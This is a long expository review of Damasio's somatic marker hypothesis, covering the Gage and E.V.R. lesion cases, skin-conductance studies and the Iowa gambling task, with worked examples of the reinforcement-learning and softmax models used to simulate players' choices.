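# The somatic marker hypothesis and the Iowa gambling task in computational models of emotion-guided decisions

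## Patients with intact intelligence and poor decisions, 1848 to 1990

In the early 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily emotional reactions, learned from the outcomes of earlier choices, help people choose well, especially when they cannot work out the odds. In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced the Iowa gambling task, a card game for studying the decisions of people with brain damage. Psychologists and computer scientists have since built many models of how people play it, some of which include a component for emotion. This research began with a few neurological patients who could reason well but still ran their lives badly.

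### Phineas Gage

The oldest case is Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman. On 13 September 1848, near Cavendish, Vermont, Gage was packing gunpowder into a drilled hole with an iron rod when the powder went off. The rod, three feet seven inches long and about thirteen pounds, went in under his left cheekbone, passed behind the eye and came out through the top of his skull. He spoke within minutes and walked up a flight of stairs to bed. He lost the sight of his left eye but could still walk, talk and remember.

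Gage's doctor, John Harlow, described a change of character in *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, a paper he read to the Massachusetts Medical Society in 1868. Gage's employers had thought him their most capable foreman, but they would not take him back. He swore, ignored advice, and made plans that he dropped almost at once. His friends said he was "no longer Gage".

Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who examined Gage, reported in 1850 that he had recovered in body and mind, and most doctors accepted this until Harlow's 1868 paper. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, cite a count of 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before that paper. Eleven followed Bigelow, and none described a change in behaviour. Writers who doubted that different parts of the brain do different jobs used Gage as evidence.

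Researchers still dispute how much Gage's case can support. Damasio (1994), in *Unpleasantness in Vermont*, the opening chapter of *Descartes' Error*, calls Harlow's account trustworthy and describes a lasting decline, guessing that Gage spent his last months drinking and brawling in San Francisco. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, went back to the four primary sources, in which Harlow's summary of the mental change takes fewer than 200 words. Macmillan sees little resemblance between these documents and the drunken drifter of later retellings. Gage worked for a year and a half at a livery stable and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for years, a job that could involve starting at four o'clock, looking after passengers in a foreign language and driving for thirteen hours on bad roads. On a web page for the University of Akron, *Psychosocial Adaptation*, Macmillan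 adds the testimony of Henry Trevitt, a doctor who knew Gage in Chile and saw "no impairment whatever" of his mental faculties. Richard Griggs checked 23 textbooks and found distortions or omissions in most, according to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage*.

The location of the wound is uncertain too, because nobody examined Gage's brain after his death in 1860 and only the skull survives. In 1994 Hanna Damasio and her colleagues fitted a modern brain into a computer model of the skull and placed the damage in both frontal lobes. Ten years later Peter Ratiu and Ion-Florin Talos worked from scans of the skull itself and placed the damage on the left side alone. Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, ran a modelled rod through the brain scans of 110 healthy men. The rod stayed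 left of the midline and destroyed about 4 percent of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and about 11 percent of the white matter, the fibres that connect one area with another. They acknowledge that nobody can know which tissue the real rod hit. Gage's case is therefore good evidence that a man can keep his speech and memory and still change in character, at least for a time, but it reveals little about what any particular part of the frontal lobes does.

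### The patient of 1985

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a much better documented case, a man they called E.V.R. He was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed the tumour and the frontal tissue it had damaged, and three months later he went back to work.

As Loring and Meador retell it, E.V.R. then left his job to go into business with a former co-worker whom the firm had dismissed, and lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him, mostly because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. He studied brands, prices and ways to pay at length before buying even small items. He could spend a whole day shaving and washing his hair, and he would not throw away dead houseplants, old phone books or six broken fans.

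Two years after the operation, psychologists could find almost nothing wrong with him. On scales where the average person scores 100, his verbal IQ was 120, his performance IQ 108 and his memory score 140. He also passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must notice when the examiner changes the rule without saying so. Many patients with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but E.V.R. completed all six rounds, two for each rule, in only 70 cards. His troubles were judged to be emotional in one evaluation, and he was sent to psychotherapy, which did not help. The authorities stopped his disability benefits until Damasio vouched for him.

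Damasio, who later wrote about him under the name Elliot, saw several possible explanations. Elliot might have lost his knowledge of how people ought to behave, he might have kept it but been unable to recall it, or he might have recalled it but been unable to reason with it. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver tested these possibilities with a set of social problems. Elliot had to say what might happen after a bank teller hands over too much money, think of ways to calm a spouse whose flower pot someone has broken, plan how to make friends in a new neighbourhood, pick the likely outcome of a scene in a cartoon, and argue through a moral dilemma about a man who could steal a drug to save his wife. He did as well as healthy people on all of them and better on the first.

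His knowledge, memory, language and logic were intact, and no laboratory test detected the defect that had ruined his life. The defect had remained stable over the eight years his doctors had followed him by the time of the report. Eslinger and Damasio did not see it in comparison patients whose damage lay higher up or further out in the frontal lobes, which suggested that it came from damage to the lower middle part.

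Elliot may have done well on Saver's problems because most of them asked him to list or describe possibilities, and his answers had no consequences for him. Real choices have drawbacks and lead to new situations that call for further choices. The Iowa card game, with its running wins and losses, was an attempt to reproduce some of this in the laboratory.

### Two brain regions and the limits of lesion evidence

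The tissue E.V.R. lost included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex is the front of the frontal lobes, ahead of the areas that control movement. Its ventromedial part is on the underside ("ventral") near the midline ("medial"), just above the eye sockets. This region overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex, and Damasio uses the two names for the same area, though other anatomists draw the border differently.

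The amygdala is a small almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe, behind the temples. It links what a person sees or hears to reward and threat and sets off bodily reactions such as a racing heart. A bundle of nerve fibres called the uncinate fasciculus connects the front of the temporal lobe, including the amygdala, with the orbitofrontal cortex. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (2015) mapped Gage's probable wound onto the brain's wiring and found this bundle among the connections the rod had cut. Cutting such connections can disable a circuit that spans several regions, even if the injury is confined to one.

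Neurologists call such an injury a lesion. In a lesion study, they compare people who have damage in one region with healthy people and with people whose damage lies elsewhere. They look for a dissociation, in which one ability fails while the rest survive. Dissociations in opposite directions are stronger evidence, because they could not both occur if frontal damage simply made everything a little worse. The nineteenth-century neurologist Paul Broca had patients with left frontal damage who lost their speech but kept their character, while Gage kept his speech but his character changed.

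Inferring a brain region's function from the effects of damage has several weaknesses, however. Damage from accidents and tumours often crosses anatomical borders. E.V.R.'s damage was larger on the right, where it reached into the white matter at the core of the frontal lobe, so his case alone cannot show that damage to the ventromedial cortex caused the defect. Researchers also seldom have test scores from before the injury.

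Damaged tissue that remains in the brain can also cause symptoms. Loring and Meador describe K.M., a man whose skull fracture at 16 had left him with epilepsy, poor judgement and a violent temper. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, though the second version of the test may have been easier. He also became pleasant company again and later served in the army. The scarred, epileptic tissue had apparently disturbed the healthy brain around it.

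Even a clean lesion does not show what the lost region did. The psychologist John Kihlstrom (2010), in *Social Neuroscience*, illustrates this with H.M., a man who could form almost no new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes. Theorists first thought that patients like him could not store memories, then that they could not retrieve them, then that they had lost one kind of memory and kept another. The interpretation changed nine times in all as psychological theory changed, while the damage stayed the same. Kihlstrom concludes that psychological theory guides the interpretation of brain data and never the reverse. That may be too strong, since the location of an injury can at least suggest which abilities to test together. But the same problem arises with E.V.R., whose frontal lobe damage could mean missing emotional signals, poor learning from losses or an inability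 to drop an old habit. Researchers would need behavioural experiments to tell these apart.

### Emotion, feeling and sweat

Damasio at first overlooked Elliot's lack of emotion. Elliot told the story of his ruin calmly, like a spectator, and Damasio noticed that he himself was more upset by it than Elliot was. Another colleague, Daniel Tranel, showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and injured people, and Elliot remarked afterwards that subjects which had once moved him strongly no longer did. Damasio summed up this condition as "to know but not to feel" and began to suspect that the missing emotion and the bad decisions were connected.

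Damasio distinguishes emotion from feeling, a usage he admits is unorthodox. An emotion is a set of changes in the body and brain that a thought or event triggers. When a person hears of a friend's death, the heart may pound, the mouth go dry and the skin turn pale, while cells in the brain stem release chemicals that alter the pace of thinking. A feeling is the person's experience of those changes together with the thought that caused them. The emotion comes first and other people can observe part of it, while the feeling is private. An emotion could therefore, in principle, influence someone who never notices it.

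Researchers usually measure the bodily side of emotion through skin conductance. They attach two electrodes to the palm or fingers and apply a small, harmless voltage. The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, controls the sweat glands there. When it becomes active, the sweat ducts fill and the skin conducts electricity slightly better, usually starting one to three seconds after the trigger. The size of the rise is a fair guide to how aroused a person is, but researchers cannot tell from it whether the arousal is pleasant, because a win, a loss and a slamming door can all produce the same curve. They also cannot tell what the person feels or whether the brain uses the bodily change.

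### Value, learning and choice

Most models of the gambling task omit bodily signals and start from expected value, the average result of choosing an option many times. It equals the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If a card pays 10 dollars nine times out of ten and costs 120 dollars the tenth time, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3 dollars. Someone who keeps drawing such cards will win most of the time but gradually lose money.

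A player who does not know the probabilities has to estimate the value from experience. The standard way to model this is learning from prediction error, the gap between what the player expected and what came:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

If the old value is 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the outcome is 100, the new value is 0 + 0.1 × (100 − 0) = 10. If the card pays 100 again, the error is 90 and the value rises to 19. If it then costs 150, the error is −169 and the value falls to 2.1.

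Applying the rule repeatedly gives a running average in which older outcomes count for less. At a learning rate of 0.1, the latest outcome has a weight of 10 percent, the one before it 9 percent and the one before that 8.1 percent. After ten draws at this rate, an estimate that starts at zero will on average have moved about 65 percent of the way to the true expected value. At a rate of 0.9, the latest outcome has a weight of 90 percent, so the estimate changes sharply from card to card.

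The model still has to turn values into choices. People do not always take the option they rate highest, and modellers allow for this with the softmax rule, which gives each option a probability. For two options A and B:

chance of choosing A = exp(c × value of A) ÷ (exp(c × value of A) + exp(c × value of B))

Here exp means 2.718... raised to the power in the parentheses, and c measures how consistently the player follows the values. If A has a value of 10 and B a value of 0, the player picks A about 73 percent of the time when c is 0.1 and about 99 percent of the time when c is 0.5. When c is 0, the player is equally likely to pick either option, whatever their values. With more than two options, the denominator gets one more term for each additional option.

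Several parameters in these equations can produce bad play. Someone with c near zero may have learned exactly which option loses money and still pick it half the time. Someone with a very high learning rate will return to a bad option after a single win. A third player may barely register losses, so the outcomes entering the learning rule are already wrong. E.V.R., who knew the right answers and acted otherwise, seems most like the player with c near zero. The comparison is loose because he could recite general knowledge about life, while the values in the model come from individual wins and losses. Those values are just numbers, and any link to a pounding heart or a damp palm depends on what a modeller adds to the equations.

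## Damasio's account of bodily markers, 1991 to 1996

Damasio proposed that Elliot's loss of emotional reactions caused his loss of judgement. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, suggested that patients like Elliot can no longer bring back the bodily states that reward and punishment once produced in similar situations. Damasio expanded the idea in a book chapter in 1991 and a popular book in 1994. Damasio (1996), in *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex*, set out the whole mechanism step by step.

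"Somatic" means bodily, and Damasio uses the word broadly to cover the muscles, the inner organs and the chemistry of the body's fluids. A somatic marker is a bodily state, or the brain's representation of one, that experience has linked to a situation and that influences a choice. Damasio limited the claim to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and did not extend it to the frontal lobes in general.

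In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio works through the case of a business owner who must decide whether to meet a possible client. The client could bring in valuable work but is also the worst enemy of the owner's best friend.

### How a marker forms

Damasio's mechanism requires the owner to have relevant past experience, but he does not describe any. Suppose that years ago she took a job from a friend's rival, the friend found out and stopped speaking to her, and she felt sick about it for weeks.

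Her brain stores the facts of that episode across many areas of the cortex. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores only a link between that kind of situation and the kind of bodily state that went with it. Damasio calls the link "dispositional", meaning that it can set off the nausea again but contains no picture of the friend or copy of the nausea.

People form most of these links in childhood and adolescence, from the reactions of parents and other children and from events themselves, and they keep forming them throughout life. Two people can form different links from the same event. The owner's business partner, for example, might have quarrelled with the same friend and felt relieved, and would then have a different marker in the same meeting.

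Damasio chose the ventromedial cortex for this role partly because of its connections. Studies of monkeys had shown that it receives signals from all the senses, directly or through other areas. It was also the only part of the frontal lobes known to send signals to the centres that control the heart, the gut and the sweat glands. It is therefore well placed to connect situations with bodily states, though the anatomy alone doesn't prove that it does.

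### The body loop and the as-if body loop

When the client calls, the owner quickly imagines the meeting, the new contract, her friend seeing the two of them together, and herself turning the work down. The image of her friend resembles the old episode and activates the stored link. The ventromedial cortex then signals to the amygdala and other structures that produce emotional reactions. The old state can then return by two routes.

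In the body loop, the owner's stomach tightens and her heart speeds up, and nerves signal these changes to the somatosensory cortices, the brain areas that register the state of the body. In the as-if body loop, the ventromedial cortex and the amygdala signal to the somatosensory cortices directly. This produces roughly the pattern of activity that a tight stomach would have caused, without the stomach changing.

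Damasio believed that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's childhood, and that the as-if loop developed as people repeatedly met the same kinds of situation. In 1994 he left open how much adults rely on each loop and guessed that this varies between people and topics. By 1996 he thought adults might use the as-if loop more often.

In the discussion printed with the 1996 paper, the Cambridge psychologist B. J. Everitt asked whether interfering with people's bodily reactions would change how they played the gambling task. Damasio answered that it should have relatively little effect in most circumstances, because adults mostly bypass the body. He added that there were hints of some influence in studies of people with damaged spinal cords or nerves, whose brains receive fewer signals from the body. Later researchers took up the question.

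Damasio's as-if loop makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If interfering with the body changes a person's choices, the body loop can explain the result, and if it doesn't, the as-if loop can. A fairer test would target something both loops need, such as the somatosensory cortices. Damasio lists these as essential to the system, so damage to them should impair decisions whichever loop a person uses.

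### From marker to choice

The bodily pattern, real or simulated, is active in the owner's brain at the same time as the image of her friend finding out. Damasio holds that this pairing marks the image as bad. If the owner notices the state, the marker is overt, and she has an unpleasant gut feeling that works as an alarm and draws her attention to that outcome.

Overt markers can also encourage a choice. In another of Damasio's examples, the owner of a failing business and her workers accept lower pay and longer hours to save it. The immediate prospect is unpleasant, but the thought of recovery brings on a pleasant bodily state that outweighs it. Damasio thinks that what people call willpower depends on such markers.

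A covert marker influences a choice without the person noticing. If the owner's attention is elsewhere, the bodily state never becomes a conscious feeling, but it can still dampen the brain circuits that make her approach things. It can also act through chemicals such as dopamine, which alter how the brain processes information. She then leans away from the meeting without knowing why. Damasio suggests that intuition comes from this covert process.

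Damasio uses bumblebees to show that a covert bias needs little machinery. After as few as three visits, a bee favours the colour of flower that has given it nectar. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski built a model of how this could happen, in which the nectar triggers a chemical signal that changes how the bee's visual and motor systems respond to that colour. As Damasio describes it, the signal acts on those systems directly rather than through the state of the bee's body. The comparison therefore supports his case less than he suggests. It shows that a simple unconscious bias can produce good choices, but the bias is a learned colour preference that involves no bodily marker.

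Markers also affect attention and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. The owner has many images competing for her attention, and the marked one stays in mind long enough for her to compare it with the others. Damasio suggests that markers do this by influencing the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. He also argues that the brain needs a standard to rank options, and that markers supply one because they reflect the person's accumulated preferences.

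All this happens before the owner begins to reason. The alarm may make her drop the meeting at once, or it may leave her with fewer options to consider. Damasio says that markers usually do not make the decision alone, and that a cost-benefit analysis can still follow. Markers can also mislead. For example, many people feel safer driving than flying because the image of a plane crash frightens them, although flying is far safer.

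Damasio argues that this early narrowing helps because memory is limited. If the owner relied on logic alone, she would have to estimate what the client will be worth over several years, how much losing a friend will hurt, and how quickly that hurt will fade. She would then have to convert money and friendship into a common unit while remembering all the intermediate results. Damasio thinks she would lose track and either choose badly or give up.

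This is a good argument that people need a shortcut, but not that the shortcut must involve the body. A stored score for each option would save as much work. The psychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess had also proposed that decisions need some kind of marker, without specifying its biology. Damasio argues that the marker is bodily because personal and social situations are tied to reward and punishment, and so to pain and pleasure, which the brain represents through the areas that register the body. A critic could accept that the brain first learns values this way and still doubt that it needs the bodily pattern each time it uses them.

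### Decisions without markers

Damasio argues that a person with damage to the ventromedial cortex can still recall the facts of a situation but cannot bring back the bodily state that went with them. The options then seem almost equal, so the person either compares them by logic alone, which is slow and may ignore the lessons of experience, or chooses at random or on impulse. Decisions that were never closely tied to bodily states should be unaffected, which would explain why such patients do well on most laboratory tests.

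Damasio illustrates his account with a patient with ventromedial damage who came to the laboratory on a day of freezing rain. The patient had driven over a patch of ice just after watching the woman ahead of him brake in panic and slide into a ditch, and he described the scene without any sign of distress. The next day Damasio offered him two dates, a few days apart, for his next visit. For almost half an hour the patient listed reasons for and against each one, including other appointments and the likely weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and put his appointment book away.

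Damasio thinks the patient drove well because he had no somatic marker to make him panic, and could not settle on a date because he had no marker to make him feel he was wasting everyone's time. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody measured the patient's bodily responses on either day.

The two kinds of failure Damasio predicts are also very different. Colombetti (2008) argues in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* that they come from separate hypotheses. The first is that markers carry a person's preferences, so someone without them deliberates endlessly and cannot choose. The second is that markers draw attention to long-term consequences, so someone without them quickly chooses the immediate reward. Colombetti finds both ideas in the 1990 paper and in most later versions. Both seem to describe E.V.R., who could spend hours choosing a restaurant but put all his money into a bad partnership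 against his family's advice. A theory that allows both failures needs a way to predict which will occur, and Damasio does not provide one.

### The picture test

In their first experiments, Damasio and his colleagues tested whether patients with ventromedial damage still have bodily reactions to things that should stir emotion. The experiments did not involve any decisions. The researchers compared healthy people, people with brain damage outside the frontal lobes, and people with damage to the ventromedial cortex on both sides. Everyone in the last group also made bad decisions in daily life.

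The researchers first checked that the sweat response worked. They startled the participants with loud noises and had them take deep breaths, and all three groups produced normal skin conductance responses. The participants then viewed hundreds of slides in silence. Most showed landscapes or abstract patterns, with an occasional disturbing picture, such as a mutilated body.

Healthy people and those with brain damage elsewhere responded strongly to the disturbing pictures and little or not at all to the neutral ones. The ventromedial patients' recordings were flat. The researchers found the same when they retested the patients and when they used new pictures and new participants. The patients had paid attention, since afterwards they could describe the pictures, name the fear or disgust in them and recall roughly when each had appeared. One remarked, much as Elliot had, that such pictures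 no longer moved him.

Damasio proposed an explanation for the difference between the noises and the pictures. A loud noise can reach the amygdala by a short route that bypasses the cortex, but a picture of a murder has to be understood before it can upset anyone. He held that the bodily reaction to the picture then depends on the links in the ventromedial cortex.

In a related experiment, *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995) showed faces to four patients with ventromedial damage on both sides. The patients recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not distinguish them from unfamiliar ones. Some people with damage further back in the brain cannot say whose face they are looking at, but their skin responds more to familiar faces. Recognising a person and reacting bodily to them must therefore depend on at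 least partly different systems.

The picture experiment had a second condition, which Damasio leaves out of his 1996 summary. According to Linquist and Bartol (2013), in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, the researchers also asked people to describe the pictures aloud as they watched, and the ventromedial patients then responded as strongly as everyone else. The patients had therefore not lost the ability to react bodily to emotional material. Linquist and Bartol suspect a problem with how the patients took in the pictures. Another possibility is that the links survive but need a stronger prompt than silent viewing. Both possibilities are hard to reconcile with Damasio's conclusion that these patients can no longer produce normal bodily responses to emotional stimuli.

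The test has other limits. Damasio selected patients who had both the brain damage and the bad decisions, so he could not find out whether people with the same damage but good judgement would also have had flat recordings. Sweating is evidence only about the body loop. If adults mostly use the as-if loop, a person could have working markers without sweating. Since the participants had nothing to decide, the results cannot show that a missing skin response leads to a bad choice.

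### Turning the account into a model

Damasio wrote no equations and left open several questions that a modeller must settle to represent a marker. To count the possible answers, Linquist and Bartol divide a decision into five stages: noticing that a decision is needed, thinking of options, thinking through what bears on them, evaluating them, and acting on the result. They split the third stage into finding the relevant considerations and knowing when to stop, and the fourth into giving each option a value and ranking the options.

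At each point a marker might be necessary or merely helpful. At six of the points it might improve speed, accuracy or both, and at the last it could only supply motivation. This gives (6 × 3 + 1) × 2 = 38 versions of the hypothesis. Passages in Damasio's writings support several of them, and Bartol and Linquist (2015) found in *How do Somatic Markers Feature in Decision Making?* that other scientists had also interpreted the hypothesis in different ways.

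The confusion is somewhat smaller than the number suggests, because a marker could do several of these jobs at once, as Linquist and Bartol accept. More interestingly, they claim that Damasio put markers at the wrong stages of decision-making. He concentrated on thinking through and evaluating options, but E.V.R. did well on Saver's social problems, which tested some of these abilities. E.V.R. may instead have failed to notice that a situation called for a decision, or failed to act on what he had decided. The 1985 report had raised both possibilities and described him as waking up with nothing to propel him into the day's routine.

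Their evidence is mostly anecdotes about one patient and his scores on problems that had no consequences for him. Linquist and Bartol also suggest that E.V.R.'s damaged cortex might act like a loose wire, sometimes missing a decision and sometimes signalling one that is not there. That would explain both his haste and his indecision, but it could explain almost any other behaviour.

A modeller also has to choose between having markers remove options and having them change the options' values, since Damasio describes markers as doing both. Suppose the owner chooses by the softmax rule, with a choice consistency c of 0.1, and values meeting the client at 10 and declining at 0. She then agrees to the meeting 73 percent of the time. If the marker subtracts 20 from the value of the meeting, she agrees 27 percent of the time. If the client then offers five times as much, the meeting is worth 50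 − 20 = 30 and she agrees 95 percent of the time. If the marker instead removes the option before she compares values, she never agrees, whatever the offer. If the marker only boosts attention and memory, it might leave the values alone and make the loss of her earlier friend fade more slowly from the average.

If missing markers make all options equal, the softmax rule chooses at random, which resembles impulsive behaviour. But the rule doesn't model how long a choice takes, so it cannot represent a man who takes half an hour to choose an appointment date. That requires a model that gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, which takes longer when the options are nearly equal. If markers instead provide foresight, as in Colombetti's second hypothesis, the modeller would model their loss by keeping the immediate rewards and removing only the later consequences.

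Finally, a modeller must choose whether to represent the body. The learned values in most choice models, like the chemical signal in the bee model, are neither a body loop nor an as-if loop, because even the as-if loop produces a pattern that represents a state of the body. To include either loop, a model would need a separate variable for the bodily state, with links from situations to that state and from the state to the choice. Simulated damage could then break the links from situations to the bodily state and leave the knowledge of wins and losses intact, which is what Damasio thinks happened to Elliot.

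## The Iowa gambling task and its first patients, 1994 to 2000

The patients in the picture experiment had nothing to decide, and a wrong answer to Saver's social problems had no consequences for them. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced a game in which players win and lose money over a long series of choices, without knowing in advance which ones pay. E.V.R. had passed every standard test, so the researchers also hoped the game would give them a first way to measure what was wrong with him.

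### The four decks

The player sits in front of four decks of cards that look the same. The experimenter lends the player 2,000 dollars in play money and asks them to make as much profit on it as possible. The player turns over one card at a time and may switch decks at any point. The experimenter stops the game after 100 cards but does not tell the player beforehand how long it will last.

Every card pays the player, 100 dollars if it comes from deck A or B and 50 dollars if it comes from deck C or D. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the experimenter announces only after the player turns the card. The order of the cards in each deck never changes, so the penalties come at the same positions for every player.

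| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards | Spread per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 losses, 1,250 in all | −250 | 134.6 |
| B | 100 | 1 loss of 1,250 | −250 | 375.0 |
| C | 50 | 5 losses, 250 in all | +250 | 28.0 |
| D | 50 | 1 loss of 250 | +250 | 75.0 |

The amounts are in dollars. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far a single card's result tends to lie from the deck's average. The spread figures come from Kalidindi, Bowman and Wyble (2005), *Using ε-greedy reinforcement learning methods to further understand ventromedial prefrontal patients' deficits*, a report by computer scientists at the University of Kent who simulated the task. They also warn that one published score card gives deck B's penalty as 125 dollars instead of 1,250. Copying that misprint into a simulation would make deck B the best deck in the game,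 with a gain of 875 dollars every ten cards.

Decks A and B lose the same amount in the long run, and decks C and D gain the same amount. Within each pair, one deck has frequent small penalties and the other has rare large ones.

### Why the bad decks look better at first

Lin, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version*, list every penalty in a later computer version of the game. Its first ten penalties add up to the original totals for each deck. Deck A has penalties on the third, fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth cards, of 150, 300, 200, 250 and 350 dollars. Deck C has penalties of 50 dollars at the same positions. Deck B has its single penalty on the ninth card and deck D on the tenth. With wins of 100 and 50 dollars a card, the running totals look like this:

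| Cards taken from the deck | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +200 | +200 | +100 | +100 |
| 4 | +250 | +400 | +150 | +200 |
| 8 | +150 | +800 | +250 | +400 |
| 9 | 0 | −350 | +250 | +450 |
| 10 | −250 | −250 | +250 | +250 |

Suppose a player starts with two cards from each deck. She has won 600 dollars, and A and B have paid twice as much as C and D. She takes six more cards from B and is 1,200 dollars ahead after 14 cards. Her next card from B pays 100 dollars and costs 1,250, which leaves her 50 dollars ahead. She then takes five cards from deck D and is 300 dollars ahead after 20 cards.

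She had good reason to stay with deck B as long as she did. Kalidindi and colleagues calculate that it has the best average of the four decks until its ninth card, and never again. Under the learning rule described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, her estimate for deck B would have risen to 57 after eight cards and fallen to −64 on the ninth. The deck's true average is −25 a card.

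Most players cannot calculate exactly how much they gain or lose from each deck. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with unusually good memories and high IQs to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and none of them could give the net gain or loss for each deck. They concluded that players have to rely on a rough sense of which decks are risky. This small exercise does not show that players lack conscious knowledge of the decks, because a person may know that deck A is worse than deck C without being able to work out by how much. Other researchers later challenged the Iowa group on whether players have such knowledge.

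### The net score

The usual measure of play is the net score:

net score = (cards from C + cards from D) − (cards from A + cards from B)

The player above took 9 good cards and 11 bad ones, so her score for the first 20 choices is −2. Over a whole game, the score can range from −100 to +100. Researchers usually also divide the game into five blocks of 20 choices, each scored from −20 to +20, to see whether a player improves.

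The Iowa group counted any total above zero as advantageous. People who pick cards at random will score 0 on average, but about a third of them will score above +10 or below −10. Kalidindi and colleagues therefore count a score as advantageous or disadvantageous only if it differs reliably from random play.

The net score also counts the two bad decks equally, although penalties are frequent in deck A and rare in deck B. This became a problem when researchers found that many healthy people like deck B.

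### The 1994 comparison

The researchers compared 44 healthy people aged 20 to 79 with E.V.R. and six similar patients, four men and two women aged 43 to 84. These patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and a documented history of bad decisions. Another nine people had damage to the back of the brain, the temporal lobes or the dorsolateral frontal cortex. Several of these nine had poor memories, which helped the researchers check whether memory problems alone would impair performance.

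Healthy players tried all the decks and at first went back to A and B. They gradually moved to C and D and only occasionally returned to A and B. E.V.R. started the same way, taking several cards from C and D, but then went back to A and B more and more often. The other ventromedial patients did much the same. Damasio adds that they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

The nine people with damage elsewhere played as well as the healthy group. The researchers compared the groups with an F test, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, so a value near 1 or below suggests no difference. The value was 0.1 between the healthy players and those with damage elsewhere, and 74.8 between the healthy players and the ventromedial patients.

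E.V.R. played again a month later, then a day after that, and once more after six months, and did not improve. Other ventromedial patients did not improve with repeated testing either. Five healthy people who also repeated the game got better each time. One bad session, or slow learning that more practice would fix, therefore does not explain the patients' failure.

This was strong evidence for a difference between the groups, but, as in the picture test, the researchers had chosen the patients partly because they made bad decisions. Many of the healthy players must also have been younger than the patients' average age. The researchers found no effect of age within either group, but six patients are too few for that check to mean much.

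Kalidindi and colleagues later pooled several Iowa studies and found that patients with damage on both sides had an average net score of −9.2, or about 45 good cards and 55 bad ones. They scored −4.7 in the first block, climbed to +2 by the third, and fell back to −4.2 in the last. They had apparently learned something about the decks by the middle of the game and then stopped acting on it. A model in which patients never learn, or prefer the bad decks throughout, would not fit this curve.

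Healthy people's scores also overlap with those of ventromedial patients, so a low score alone is poor evidence that a particular person has brain damage. Bechara (2003), in *Risky Business*, set the upper limit of the impaired range at about 10, the best score of any ventromedial patient. Of healthy people, 27 percent scored in that range, as did 63 percent of people dependent on alcohol or stimulants.

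### Three explanations and the reversed decks

Bechara and colleagues considered three reasons why the patients might prefer decks with large wins and larger losses. The patients might be so sensitive to reward that a win of 100 dollars outweighs any later penalty. They might be insensitive to punishment. Or they might be insensitive to future consequences, good or bad, and choose based on what each deck offers immediately.

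All three explanations predict bad play in the original game. To separate them, the researchers built four new decks in which every card costs money and some also bring a win.

| Deck | Cost of every card | Wins in ten cards | Net result of ten cards | Spread per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | 1 win of 1,250 | +250 | 375.0 |
| F | 50 | 5 wins, 250 in all | −250 | 29.0 |
| G | 100 | 5 wins, 1,250 in all | +250 | 135.6 |
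| H | 50 | 1 win of 250 | −250 | 75.0 |

These are roughly the old decks with the signs reversed. E corresponds to B, G to A, F to C and H to D. The good decks are now E and G, which cost more on every card but pay more in the end, so the net score is (E + G) − (F + H).

Someone who craves large wins should prefer E and G and so play well. Someone who hardly notices losses should also play well, because the 100-dollar cost would not put them off. Only a person who attends to the immediate cost and ignores the later wins should choose F and H, which cost less on every card but lose money overall.

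The 1994 paper mentioned early, unpublished results from this game, and Bechara, Tranel and Damasio (2000) reported the full study in *Characterization of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions*. The patients chose the bad decks in both games. Their skin conductance responses after wins and losses did not differ significantly from those of healthy players, which also suggests that they registered both the wins and the losses. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future, and called the condition "myopia for the future".

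The 1994 experiment had already given some reason to doubt that the patients were insensitive to punishment. After a large loss, they avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but they went back to it sooner, after only a few more choices.

The learning rule alone does not explain this early return. It changes a deck's value only when the player draws from that deck, so the value of −64 in the example would stay at −64 while the player drew from other decks. To reproduce the return, a modeller has to add something, such as a memory of losses that fades or choices that follow the values less consistently.

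Kalidindi and colleagues describe the result with the reversed cards a little differently. They report that the patients had a net score of about 1, choosing almost evenly between good and bad decks, and clearly preferred the bad decks only in a later computer version. An even split is still hard to explain by a craving for reward or an indifference to loss, since either should have led the patients to E and G. But it is weaker evidence that they were choosing by immediate cost, because someone who had learned nothing about the decks would score about the same.

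Damasio also considered whether the patients might be unable to suppress a basic urge to reach for rewards. People may learn this restraint early in life, and brain damage could remove it. Damasio thought this could not be the whole cause because the game is complex, the players know a great deal, and they keep playing badly for so long. The reversed decks are better evidence against it, since they offer no immediate reward.

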